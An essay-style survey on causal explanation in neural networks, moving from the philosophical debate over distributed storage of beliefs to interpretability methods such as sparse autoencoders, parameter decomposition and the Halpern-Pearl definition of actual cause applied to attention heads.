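These weights are the sum of (1.5, 1.5) and (0.5, −0.5). The first pair stores only the first answer, since it gives 3 for the first input and 0 for the second. The second pair gives 0 and 1, so it stores only the second answer. Each of the two original weights therefore combines a part from each answer.

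When the input is (1, 1), both weights are active, but the part that stores the second answer contributes 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. If we delete that part, the network still answers 3. The second answer has no effect on this output even though every connection that stores it is active, so the inference that Forster and Saidel criticise is invalid.

This example works because it is linear and because the two inputs are at right angles, so that a part matched to one gives zero for the other. Network A's inputs overlap heavily and its hidden units are not linear, so it may be impossible to remove "Dogs have fur" without disturbing "Dogs have paws". The example disproves the claim that shared storage always rules out separate causes, but it does not show that a given network has them.

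A defender of Ramsey and colleagues might say that the two answers in the example are not truly distributed, since each has its own direction in weight space. That may be a fair use of "distributed". But the defender has then conceded what a researcher needs, because a researcher can alter a direction while leaving the rest alone.

Ramsey and colleagues foresaw a version of this objection. A word processor may scatter parts of a sentence across a computer's memory, so that someone looking at the memory could hardly tell where the sentence is. Yet a person who knew the system well enough could erase that sentence and no other. Ramsey and colleagues admitted that networks might store propositions in a similarly hidden way, and that discovering this would seriously undermine their argument. They thought their critics had to show that this was likely, which nobody had done by 1990.

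Egan identifies the same gap in the argument. Ramsey and colleagues infer that, because a network has no discrete part for a given proposition, the representation of that proposition plays no causal role. This follows only if a representation must be a discrete part to have effects, and they give no argument for that. A pattern spread over a thousand units might still have effects as a whole.

Egan adds that such a pattern could still be a cause even if a theory of networks didn't include it. She compares it to the gene responsible for sickle-cell anaemia. The chemical structure that makes up the gene probably has no special significance in biochemistry, but geneticists have evidence that the gene plays a distinct role in how the disease develops, so they can still say that the gene causes the disease. A researcher who names a stored proposition as the cause of an output would need comparable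 evidence, so Egan's comparison shows only that the claim could be true.

### Clark's counterfactual test

Clark (1991), in *Radical Ascent*, tried to identify single beliefs as causes without looking for discrete states. On his account, a belief caused an action if the person would not have performed the action without it. Suppose someone sees a car crash and dials 999. They would not have dialled without the belief that there had been a crash, but they would still have dialled without the belief that cats have fur. The belief about the crash was therefore a cause and the belief about cats was not, however the brain stores them.

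Clark applies the counterfactual test only to what he calls true believers, which must grasp the concepts in their beliefs and have a conscious mental life. His defence therefore doesn't automatically extend to language models, although one could use the test without that restriction.

In *Do True Believers Exist?*, Stich replies with an example in which Clouseau's belief about the train leads him to conclude that the butler is lying, while his belief about the hotel plays no part. Without the belief about the train, he might have remembered that the hotel was closed and reached the same conclusion. Clark's test would then imply that the belief about the train was not a cause, although it was. Stich notes that such cases are common, since people often have several beliefs that would lead them to the same conclusion.

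The objection succeeds against Clark's definition, but it isn't specific to distributed storage. A semantic network could have the same problem, because if one node were missing, the search might find another that gave the same answer. Formal definitions of actual cause try to deal with such backups.

Distributed storage creates a different difficulty for Clark, who has to say what the network would have been like without the belief. In the network with two weights, there is only one way to reduce the second answer to 0 and keep the first at 3. In Network A there may be many ways to remove "Dogs have legs", and they may lead to different judgements about "Cats have legs". A claim about what the network would have done without the belief therefore has no definite truth value until someone specifies how the belief is removed. Retraining the network without that proposition wouldn't isolate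 it, because changing one proposition in the list alters weights throughout, as Network B shows.

In the same reply, Stich gave up part of his earlier position and concluded that eliminativism was probably neither true nor false. Even if folk psychology makes many false claims about beliefs, one needs a theory of what the word "belief" refers to before concluding that there are no beliefs, and he doubted that any theory is correct for such cases. This change does not affect the argument about networks.

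### Knowledge in the weights and activity on one occasion

Ramsey and colleagues were mainly interested in beliefs that last. Most people, for example, have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, even while asleep. In a network, the weights and biases last, and the argument from distributed storage is about them.

Some critics suggested looking at activations instead. When Network A receives "Dogs have fur", its four hidden units take the values (21, 75, 73, 12), and the critics proposed that this pattern is the network's representation of the proposition. Ramsey and colleagues answered that the pattern exists only while the network is processing that input, and that a network has at most one pattern of activation at a time, whereas a person has many beliefs at once.

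Other critics identified the belief with the network's disposition to produce the pattern. A disposition does last, but Ramsey and colleagues replied that the dispositions of Network A are inseparable, so it makes no sense to say that one helped produce an answer while another played no part.

The answer about activations is reasonable for the question of what a lasting belief is, but it has much less force for the question of what caused one output, because the cause of a single event needn't outlast it. Egan sees no reason to treat the two questions alike. She suggests that a network's learning history and weights may explain its standing beliefs, while the current activation of its hidden units may explain the beliefs active in a particular episode. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, divides the attitudes of neural networks in the same way,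 placing inactive ones in the weights and active ones in the activations.

In the "Austin" example, the model's knowledge that Austin is the capital of Texas is stored in its weights. If the weights mix that fact with thousands of others, it may make no sense to ask whether that fact, rather than another, produced the answer. But the pattern that Lindsey and colleagues labelled "Texas" consists of activations that arose in response to the prompt, so the argument from distributed storage doesn't apply to it.

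A network's single pattern of activations can be the sum of several smaller patterns, just as the weights (2, 1) were the sum of two parts. Having only one pattern at a time therefore doesn't rule out tracing an output to a particular cause either. The argument would apply to activations only if these sums could not be separated into their parts.

Whether or not the argument succeeds, researchers can still show that a particular unit made a difference to an output. A researcher could give Network A the input "Dogs have fur", replace the second hidden unit's value with the one it takes for "Fish have fleas", and compute the output again. If the output fell from above 0.9 to below 0.1, the unit's activation made a difference to the answer, relative to that replacement. This is compatible with the position of Ramsey and colleagues, who accept that many units and weights play a role in each computation.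 They deny only that any of these parts acts as the representation of one proposition.

### Editing facts in a language model

Ramsey and colleagues conceded that hidden separate storage was possible, and researchers can now look for it. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) does so using the philosopher Martin Davies's account of tacit knowledge. On this account, a system has tacit knowledge of a rule if the rule corresponds to an internal structure that guides the system's behaviour, even though nobody can simply read the rule off the system. A system can behave as if it followed the rule without having such a structure.

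Budding imagines a network that completes prompts about tourist attractions with "Paris" or "Berlin". It might use a single internal process for every prompt about the Eiffel Tower, which Davies calls a causal common factor, or it might have memorised each prompt and its answer as a separate pair. Both networks would give the same answers, but they would respond differently to an intervention. Changing the common factor would alter the answers to all the Eiffel Tower prompts, while changing one memorised pair would alter only one answer.

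Davies thought that networks with distributed representations lack such factors. The internal pattern for "coffee" differs between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so he saw no shared property that would send both through the same process. Budding replies that a model only needs to place inputs with similar meanings close together and then process them in the same way, so the patterns don't have to be identical.

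Budding's main evidence comes from experiments that Kevin Meng and colleagues published in 2022. They corrupted a model's activations so that it no longer answered a factual prompt correctly, then restored the original activations piece by piece to see which ones brought the right answer back. MLP blocks in the middle layers were important. They then edited the weights of one such block so that the model associated the Eiffel Tower with Rome. The new answer largely carried over to paraphrases of the prompt, and the edit left most unrelated facts unchanged. She regards this as preliminary evidence of causal common factors.

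If she is right, facts in a language model are easier to separate than propositions in Network A appear to be, which weakens the first conclusion. But the separation was imperfect. Some edits failed to carry over to paraphrases, and others affected unrelated facts. More seriously, Peter Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that edits elsewhere worked about as well as edits in the places Meng's method had picked out. So a successful edit shows that one can write a new fact into a block, but not that the old fact was stored there.

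Even a well-established common factor would not settle what caused a single output, because the evidence for it shows only a regularity across cases. As with the Texas pattern, a memorised phrase might still have produced a particular answer.

### From active concepts to the cause of one output

Finding an active concept is also not enough to establish a belief or a goal. Chalmers points out that if the concepts *kill* and *humans* are active in a system, it may be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Even identifying the whole proposition is not enough, because a system that represents a war may believe that the war has happened or may have it as a goal.

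Chalmers therefore proposes a long-term project called thought logging, in which researchers would record an AI system's most relevant propositional attitudes over time. He includes generalised attitudes that don't require a mind, such as a thermostat representing the temperature as 60 degrees and aiming at 70. The argument about storage doesn't show that the project is impossible, because the log would include active attitudes, which he locates in activations. But a list of active attitudes wouldn't show which of them were causes. Both of Alice's desires might have been active on her way to the office, and the log would still have to record which one made her go there.

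Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe how researchers could test a claim about what an internal state represented when a model made a single error. Suppose a model writes a plural verb after a singular subject, and a researcher suspects that an internal state misrepresented the subject as plural. The researcher trains a probe, a simple classifier, to classify subjects as singular or plural from the model's activations on other sentences, then checks whether it classifies the subject as plural in the case of the error. If it does, the researcher shifts the activations towards "singular", leaves the other information intact, and checks whether the model now writes the right verb.

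A positive result would be evidence that false content caused this error, although Millière and Buckner stress that the evidence could be overturned. They also say that this evidence presupposes a theory of what the state is supposed to represent. Without such a theory, the state is only a link in a causal chain and can't misrepresent anything.

The test gives a clear meaning to the kind of question that Ramsey and colleagues thought made no sense for stored propositions. Like the test for a deception pattern, it relies on a rough regularity, because the probe has to work on other sentences. The researcher must also be able to change the subject's number without changing anything else that matters, which is functional discreteness applied to activations. Ramsey and colleagues did not show that activations lack this property, and a network with four hidden units could not have settled the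 question for models with many thousands. Anyone who makes a content claim about one output still has to show that the relevant activations can be separated in this way.

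## Experiments that look for separable features in distributed activations

Separating a language model's activations neuron by neuron, the most obvious method, rarely works because most neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives the example of a neuron that is active for city names, date formats and pieces of program code. If this neuron is active when a model writes "Austin", we can't tell from that alone whether the model was processing a city or a date.

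### Superposition

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, proposed an explanation for polysemantic neurons and demonstrated it in very small networks. A space with n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but far more that are almost at right angles. A network that uses these almost perpendicular directions can store more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. However, the features interfere with one another, so when one is active, others appear slightly active too. This interference causes few problems if the features are sparse (each is active on few inputs), because two features that interfere are then seldom active together.

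Their network takes a list of feature values x, compresses it into a shorter list h, and tries to recover the original:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero, which removes some of the interference. In one experiment, the network had to store five features of different importance in two dimensions. When all five were active most of the time, it kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, it stored four in two pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. A version without the ReLU never stored more features than it had dimensions.

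Here the researchers had chosen the features themselves, so they could check what the network did with them. Nobody has a list of the features in a language model. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear how far their results extend to real networks, and the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still presents superposition as a hypothesis.

### One activation with two descriptions

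Superposition can make the cause of a single output ambiguous even for a researcher who knows every feature direction. Elhage and colleagues point out that when too many overlapping features are active together, several different combinations of features may explain the same activation.

A case with three features is enough to show this. If the features are equally important and equally sparse, the best way to store them in two dimensions is as an equilateral triangle. Let a, b and c be directions of length 1 at 0, 120 and 240 degrees:

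a = (1, 0)

b = (−0.5, 0.866)

c = (−0.5, −0.866)

These add up to zero, so a + b = −c. Suppose a researcher observes the activation (0.5, 0.866). It equals both a + b and −c.

Now suppose that an output reads direction a, meaning that it measures how far the activation points that way. It receives 0.5, and there are two accounts of why:

- Features a and b are both active at strength 1. Feature a contributes 1, and b contributes −0.5 because it points partly away from a.
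- Feature c is active at strength −1 and contributes −1 × −0.5 = 0.5. Features a and b are not active at all.

In the first account, a causes the output and b counteracts a, while in the second, c is the cause. Intervening on the activation doesn't show which account is true, because the output depends only on the sum. Under either account, subtracting a changes the output from 0.5 to −0.5, and subtracting −c changes it from 0.5 to 0.

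The researcher has to add a rule to choose between the accounts, because strengths of 1 + t for a, 1 + t for b and t for c give the same activation for any number t. If strengths cannot be negative and the researcher minimises their sum, then t = 0 and the cause is a and b together. If negative strengths are allowed and the researcher minimises the sum of their absolute values, then t = −1 and the cause is c, with a total of 1 instead of 2.

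Elhage and colleagues generated only features with non-negative values, so the first rule is correct for their networks. For a language model, any such rule is an assumption about how the model stores information.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

The sparse autoencoder, the most common tool for finding feature directions, has a rule of this kind built into it. Researchers run a language model on a large body of text, record the activations at one place in the network, and train a second network to reconstruct them. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give its two steps:

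f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Here x is the recorded activation, f is a list of feature strengths, and x̂ is the reconstruction. The function σ makes every strength positive or zero. Each column of W_dec is a learned feature, which is a direction in activation space. Researchers call the set of features a dictionary, and it usually contains many more features than the activation has dimensions.

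Training minimises a loss with two main terms:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f)

The first term penalises reconstruction errors, the second penalises explanations that use too many features, and λ sets the balance between them. In the original version, S(f) is the sum of the strengths, so training favours non-negative strengths with a small sum, as the first rule in the triangle example does. A later version called TopK drops this penalty and keeps only the k largest strengths for each activation.

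Researchers work out what each feature means after this training, which does not label them, by reading texts in which the feature is active or by having a language model read them. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, many learned features have a more consistent meaning than single neurons do, and changing some of them changes what the model does.

The reconstruction is never exact. Leask and colleagues trained eight dictionaries on GPT-2, a small OpenAI language model. The average squared error fell from 2.72 with 768 features to 1.14 with 98,304, so 128 times as many features removed only 58% of the error. The remainder, x − x̂, can greatly affect the model's predictions. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier test on OpenAI's much larger GPT-4, which used a dictionary of 16 million features for a single layer. With the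 reconstruction in place of the real activations, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as it had after 10% of its training computation. When someone traces one output through a dictionary, part of the cause may therefore lie in the remainder, which the dictionary's features don't represent.

A transcoder is built in the same way but has a different target. It takes the activation that enters an MLP block and predicts what the block will produce:

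loss = ‖MLP(x) − ŷ‖² + λS(f)

A transcoder's features describe a step in the computation, while those of a sparse autoencoder describe a state. A per-layer transcoder replaces one block, and a feature in a cross-layer transcoder can contribute to several layers. Researchers use transcoders to build graphs for single prompts. Bushnaq and colleagues object that a transcoder is a simpler kind of function than the block it replaces, which makes it hard to relate its features to the model's weights. A transcoder could predict a block's output correctly using steps that the block doesn't take.

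### Dictionaries that differ only in the random seed

If the learned features are the network's own units, two dictionaries trained on the same activations should contain the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this on Pythia 160M, a small research model, in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained two dictionaries of 32,768 features on the same 8 billion text tokens in the same order, so the dictionaries differed only in their random starting values. An algorithm paired the features one to one. A pair counted as shared if the two features' directions were within about 45 degrees of each other (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7), both in the weights that detect a feature and in the weights that write it into the reconstruction.

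Only 42% of the features were shared between the two dictionaries. The figure was 30% for Llama 3 8B, a larger model from Meta, with a dictionary of about 131,000 features. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine dictionaries on Pythia, about 35% of features still appeared in just one of them. Some of these features were easy to interpret. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its closest counterpart in the second dictionary had an unrelated meaning.

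Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, report more favourable results from 96 TopK dictionaries trained on one layer of GPT-2. They counted how often each of 16,384 features reappeared in the other 95 dictionaries. About 52% were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the others, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in 5% or fewer. They used a different model and compared only the directions that write the features, so these percentages aren't directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's.

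The unstable features also mattered less to GPT-2's predictions. Removing them from the reconstruction did little harm, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones. This is reassuring about the model's average behaviour, but less so about a single output. The unstable features were active on an average of 0.18% of text tokens, and one of them could still be decisive for the output on a token where it is active.

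Instability partly depends on the training method. Dictionaries trained with the original penalty had almost no unstable features (0.3%), but they captured 83% of the variance in the activations, compared with 89% for the TopK dictionaries. More training reduced the share of unstable features until it levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion text tokens.

Gerasimov and colleagues also found that although the individual directions changed from one dictionary to the next, together they filled much the same region of activation space. To see how this could happen, they built artificial data from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The dictionaries recovered the other 80 almost perfectly each time. Learned features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because many sets of directions describe a crowded plane about equally well. The triangle example has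 a milder form of this difficulty, since its directions are known and only their strengths are in doubt. A researcher might therefore be able to establish reliably that an output depended on a certain region without being able to tell which feature in it was responsible.

A readable description is weak evidence that a feature is real. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing, automatic tests could still give the features' descriptions high scores. But the share of features that reappeared across seeds fell sharply, so reappearance is a useful additional check.

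### Features that split, disappear or combine

The size of the dictionary, as well as the seed, affects which features it contains. In an example of feature splitting, Leask and colleagues describe a feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, that became three features in a larger dictionary: one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded text. In feature absorption, a specific feature activates in place of a general one. Paulo and Belrose cite an example from earlier work in which a feature for words that start with "L" may stay inactive on "lion" because the dictionary also has a feature for that word. A researcher tracing an output about lions could wrongly conclude that the first letter played no part in it.

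Leask and colleagues asked whether any dictionary could be canonical, meaning unique, complete and made of features that cannot be divided further. To test completeness, they added features from larger dictionaries to smaller ones. Some improved the reconstruction, which showed that the smaller dictionary was incomplete. Others made it worse because they repeated what the smaller dictionary already contained. In one dictionary of 1,536 features, 657 features, including one for the phrase "make sure", had no close match in the dictionary half its size.

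One experiment tested whether features can be divided by training a second autoencoder on a dictionary's 49,152 feature directions instead of on activations. The second autoencoder had 2,304 features and used about four of them to describe each direction. The direction for Albert Einstein broke down into features for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that begin with a capital "E". Given only such a breakdown, a language model picked the right original feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

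The sparsity penalty helps explain these combinations. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes separately. A dictionary with six features needs two of them to describe a blue square, while a dictionary with nine can do it with one, because it can have a feature for each combination. The larger dictionary gives a sparser description, although the network has no separate unit for "blue square".

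The breakdowns explained only 55% of the variance in the feature directions, so the Einstein direction may contain something that its parts leave out. Even so, the result makes it hard to treat a learned feature as the smallest unit of a cause. If a model writes "relativity" after a passage about Einstein, a researcher using one dictionary might trace the word to an Einstein feature, while a researcher using another might trace it to features for scientists and for Germany. Both could be reasonable descriptions of the same activation, but only the second lets a researcher remove "Germany" and keep "scientist".

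Leask and colleagues sensibly advise researchers to choose a dictionary size that suits the task. A difference claim can still hold when the dictionary is chosen this way, because a researcher can change a direction and see whether the output changes even if the direction isn't canonical. The content claim is less secure, because what the direction is said to represent can change with the dictionary.

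### Networks trained with few weights

One response is to train networks whose features are easier to separate. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections and it was harder for the model to spread a concept over many neurons.

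The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do it while everything outside the circuit was fixed at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. When the researchers removed only the circuit, performance on the task fell sharply.

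One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. An early MLP block produces two signals at the opening mark, one for the presence of a quotation mark and one for whether it is single or double. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the text, where it determines the answer. For this task, one can trace an output to its cause through individual weights without fitting a dictionary.

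Gao and colleagues found this quotation circuit by running the model on many examples of the task, but they also considered whether someone could trace it without those examples. They were optimistic about this circuit, whose main parts have only 41 connections to the whole network, 9 of which the circuit uses. They were much less optimistic about a circuit that counts nested brackets. Its main parts have 283 connections, and parts omitted from their account add another 1,217.

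Single weights are harder to explain. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, removed one weight at a time and had a language model propose a short rule for when that weight matters. A rule passed if it accounted for at least 75% of the weight's effect, averaged over ten samples of new text, and did so reliably. Rules passed for 15.0% and 9.6% of the nonzero weights in two sparse models, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary models. Sparse training helped, but most of the nonzero weights in the sparse models still had no rule that passed.

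These networks can't replace the models people use. Gao and colleagues estimate that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability. Some concepts in the harder tasks were also still spread over several nodes. In preliminary experiments, they trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one and learned to translate between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model's activations, the ordinary model became much more likely to choose the other mark. This suggests that the two models held related information, but a circuit in the sparse model isn't a record of how the ordinary model produced a particular output.

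### Dividing the weights into parts

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders describe activations, so they don't resolve Ramsey and colleagues' argument about stored knowledge, which used Network A. Parameter decomposition analyses the weights instead. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) proposed writing a trained network's weights as a sum of parts, so that on any one input a researcher could remove most of the parts without changing the output. A simple example is the earlier network with weights (2, 1), which splits into one part for each answer.

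*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) sets three requirements: the parts must add up to the original weights, the network should need as few of them as possible for any one input, and each part should be simple. In recent versions a part of a weight matrix W consists of two directions:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) explains that v determines what a part reads from the activations and u determines what it writes. A separate measure shows when the part matters.

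Bushnaq and colleagues applied this to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They allowed for 38,912 parts, of which about 10,000 were in use. On average, 205 of these mattered at each position in a text. Many had a recognisable role. For example, one responded to words such as "and" and "or", and another to line breaks.

The method treats parts as unneeded only if they can be removed in any combination, wholly or partly, without changing the output. If two parts cancel each other out, removing both would change nothing, but removing either one alone would, so the method counts both as important. A test that only removed all the apparently unneeded parts together would miss them.

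This requirement also discourages splitting. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available parts from half to four times the original, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 (by a slightly different count). The number of transcoder features in use grew roughly in line with dictionary size. This is the best evidence so far that a method can determine the number of units without the researcher choosing it, though a stable number doesn't prove that these are the units the network itself uses.

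The decomposition was only partly accurate. When the model ran with only the parts that the method marked as important, it predicted text about as well as the original model had after 12% of its training computation. Bushnaq and colleagues also searched for the most damaging combination of supposedly unneeded parts to remove. Removing the combination found by a 20-step search changed the model's predictions moderately, but removing the one found by a 160-step search changed them about 30 times as much, by a standard measure of the difference between probabilities. They argue that complete resistance to such searches may not be desirable. Still, any claim that an output did not need a part depends on which removals researchers have tried.

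The results support the reply that information stored together can still have separate effects, at least approximately and in a small model. They don't identify stored propositions of the kind Ramsey and colleagues had in mind. A part that responds to "and" is a mechanism rather than a proposition, and nobody has shown that knowledge such as "Dogs have fur" corresponds to one part or a fixed group of parts.

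### How naming a feature draws on other cases

All these ways of naming an active feature use evidence from far more than one forward pass. Gerasimov and colleagues trained each of their main dictionaries on activations from 1 billion text tokens. A single activation wouldn't be enough, because a dictionary with just one feature, pointing in the same direction as that activation, would reconstruct it perfectly with the fewest possible features but wouldn't reveal what it consists of.

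Other inputs could also make one account of the triangle example more plausible. If activations along a alone and b alone are common, a + b is probably a combination of two features. If those activations never occur but activations along −c are common, it is more reasonable to treat −c as a single signal.

The Texas features that Lindsey and colleagues found depended on other cases even before anyone labelled them, because finding the directions required training on those cases.

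Using a sparse autoencoder to trace one output does not assume a general claim about the model's behaviour. The autoencoder learns only from activations, so its dictionary records which patterns recur inside the model, not what the model writes when they occur. A researcher could have a reliable Texas feature without knowing whether it usually leads the model to name the right capital. Parameter decomposition relies more on the model's general behaviour, because its training compares the model's outputs with and without certain parts across the whole body of text.

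A researcher who wants to avoid both can claim that something larger, such as the entire activation at the word "Dallas", made a difference to the output, and test this by replacing it with the activation from another prompt. Whether that claim is true doesn't depend on a dictionary of features, but the claim identifies the cause only by its position and a list of numbers.

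## Definitions of a single cause and the interventions that test them

Replacing an activation and running the model again is a version of the but-for test, which lawyers use to decide whether one event caused another. A driver's speeding caused a crash if the crash would not have happened but for the speeding. The philosopher David Lewis made the idea precise in 1973. In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) gives Lewis's conditions for an event E to depend on an event C: E would have occurred if C had, and would not have occurred if C had not.

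The counterpart in a neural network is ablation, which removes the contribution of one part. If a model writes "Austin" but writes something else when a researcher ablates an attention head, that head passes the but-for test for that output.

The test is about causation between particular events, which philosophers call actual causation. *Synergizing Large Language Models and Theory for Human-like Causal Reasoning* (Zhang, Cong and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of whether Fred's smoking was responsible for his lung cancer, as opposed to whether smoking causes lung cancer in general.

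If a part passes the but-for test, it made a difference to the output, but a part that fails may still have been a cause, because something else could have produced the same output without it.

### The modified Halpern-Pearl definition

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a definition of actual cause that allows for such backups. It has gone through several revisions. Halpern published the latest, known as the modified definition, in 2015. Strobel, Azeem and Leue (2026) set it out in full in *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs*.

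The definition applies to a causal model M, which is a set of variables, each with an equation that gives its value. The context u is everything M takes as given. In a language model, the variables could be the outputs of the attention heads. The weights then supply the equations, so applying the definition doesn't require settling Anscombe and Davidson's disagreement about laws. The context is the prompt and any random draws.

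Let φ be the outcome, such as "the model writes 'Austin'". The notation (M, u) ⊨ φ means that φ is true in this model and context, ¬φ means that φ is false, and [X ← x′] means that someone intervenes to set X to the value x′. A set of variables X with the values x is an actual cause of φ if it meets three conditions:

- **AC1:** (M, u) ⊨ X = x and (M, u) ⊨ φ. The variables really had these values, and the outcome really occurred.
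- **AC2:** There is a set W of other variables, with actual values w, and there are alternative values x′ such that (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ. The outcome would not have occurred if X had been different and W had stayed as it was.
- **AC3:** No smaller part of X meets AC1 and AC2, so the cause includes nothing unnecessary.

If W is empty, AC2 is the but-for test. Otherwise, the researcher holds the parts of the system in W at their actual values, and only those values, so that they can't react to the change.

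### Two heads that can each produce the answer

A hypothetical network outputs "yes" when its heads' contributions sum to at least 2, and "no" otherwise. Head A contributes 3. Head B is a backup that contributes 3 if someone removes A, and 0 otherwise.

Actual run: 3 + 0 = 3, so "yes"

A removed: 0 + 3 = 3, so "yes"

A removed and B held at 0: 0 + 0 = 0, so "no"

Ablating A doesn't change the output, so A fails the but-for test. But ablating A while holding B at its actual value of 0 flips the output, so A meets AC2 with W = {B}. A also meets AC1, and it meets AC3 because a single variable has no smaller part that could be the cause. Head A is therefore an actual cause of "yes", but head B is not, because raising its value from 0 to 3 would only add to the total.

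In the philosopher Ned Hall's example of what philosophers call preemption, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it if she hadn't thrown. If we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw was a cause.

If the two rocks hit the bottle together, the case is one of overdetermination. In the corresponding network, both heads always contribute 3.

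Actual run: 3 + 3 = 6, so "yes"

A removed: 0 + 3 = 3, so "yes"

B removed: 3 + 0 = 3, so "yes"

Both removed: 0 + 0 = 0, so "no"

Holding B fixed no longer helps, because its actual value is 3. The pair of heads meets AC2, and it meets AC3 because neither head meets AC2 alone. The pair is therefore the cause, and each head is only part of it. The definition at least doesn't treat both rocks as irrelevant to the bottle breaking, though it may seem odd to deny that either rock broke it by itself.

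These verdicts depend on which alternative values we allow. If A could take the value −3 as well as 0, then changing A alone would bring the total to 0, and A would be a cause on its own. AC2 requires only that some suitable alternative exists. If any activation, however extreme, counts as an alternative, nearly every component connected to the output will be a cause of it. The definition includes no criterion for which values are reasonable, so researchers have to decide.

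Holding other parts fixed can also identify questionable causes. Suppose an early head contributes 3, a later head contributes −3 whenever the early head is active, and the rest of the network contributes 3. The total is 3, and removing the early head leaves it at 3 because the later head then stops subtracting. But if we hold the later head at −3, removing the early head lowers the total to 0. The early head therefore counts as a cause of "yes", even though the later head merely cancels its contribution and no other part would have replaced it. I would hesitate to say that the network wrote "yes" because of this head.

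Albantakis, Marshall and colleagues (2017), in *What caused what?*, object that researchers have repaired definitions like this one after each new counterexample, which gives little confidence that the definitions work in untested cases. One of their examples is AlphaGo, a program that plays Go. Engineers can record everything that happens inside it and still not know why it chose a particular move. Albantakis and colleagues average over every state that the other parts could be in, instead of looking for one suitable set of variables to hold fixed.

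In the overdetermined network, each head can contribute 0 or 3, and three of the four combinations give "yes". When A contributes 3, the answer is "yes" whatever B contributes, so A's actual value of 3 raises the probability of "yes" from 75% to 100%. The same is true of B. This measure matches the intuition that each head mattered. However, it gives equal weight to states that might never occur with the prompt, and a language model has far too many states to average over.

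The Halpern-Pearl definition also takes a lot of computation to apply. Strobel and colleagues applied it to the yes-or-no input features of small classifiers, such as whether a loan applicant has a high income, rather than to internal states. With 28 variables, there were up to 2.3 × 10¹³ ways to choose a possible cause and a set of other variables to hold fixed. Their program could find all the smallest causes within three minutes by ruling out many combinations at once. In 68.7% of the cases, there was more than one smallest cause. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads. If a researcher can change each head, hold it fixed or leave it free, there are 3¹⁴⁴ combinations, or about 5 × 10⁶⁸.

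### Backup heads in language models

Preemption also occurs in real models. Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". They found a circuit of 26 attention heads, including "name mover" heads that copy the right name to the end of the sentence. When they ablated the name movers, other heads, which they called "backup name movers", copied the name instead.

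Tom McGrath and colleagues found a similar effect in 2023. When they ablated whole attention layers, later layers compensated. This compensation is called self-repair, or the Hydra effect.

Mueller first warns that researchers who ablate one component at a time will systematically miss redundant causes. If a primary head masks a backup, they may find the backup only after removing the primary. If the causes act simultaneously, they may have no evidence of which components to remove together.

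Measuring logits as well as the chosen word solves part of this problem. In the overdetermined network, removing A lowers the total from 6 to 3, even though the answer is still "yes". Mueller notes that contributions in neural networks usually add up like this, and that by 2024 nobody had shown true simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. But measuring logits doesn't help in the preemption example, where the total stays at 3. It may also help little if a later step levels off. Mueller imagines one neuron for geographical terms and another for political terms, each able to drive a third neuron for country names close to its maximum. Removing just one would then have little effect.

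*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) applies Halpern's idea directly. The researchers patch some heads and hold certain later heads at their original values, so that the later heads can't compensate. When they scored the GPT-2 heads without holding anything fixed, the name movers scored 0.14 and the backups 0.74, so the backups looked more important. With later heads held fixed, the name movers scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60.

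Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, report instead that the backup heads score low when researchers patch them individually. The results might conflict because the two teams chose replacement prompts or grouped the heads differently. Both results are still reasons not to equate a head's individual score with its role.

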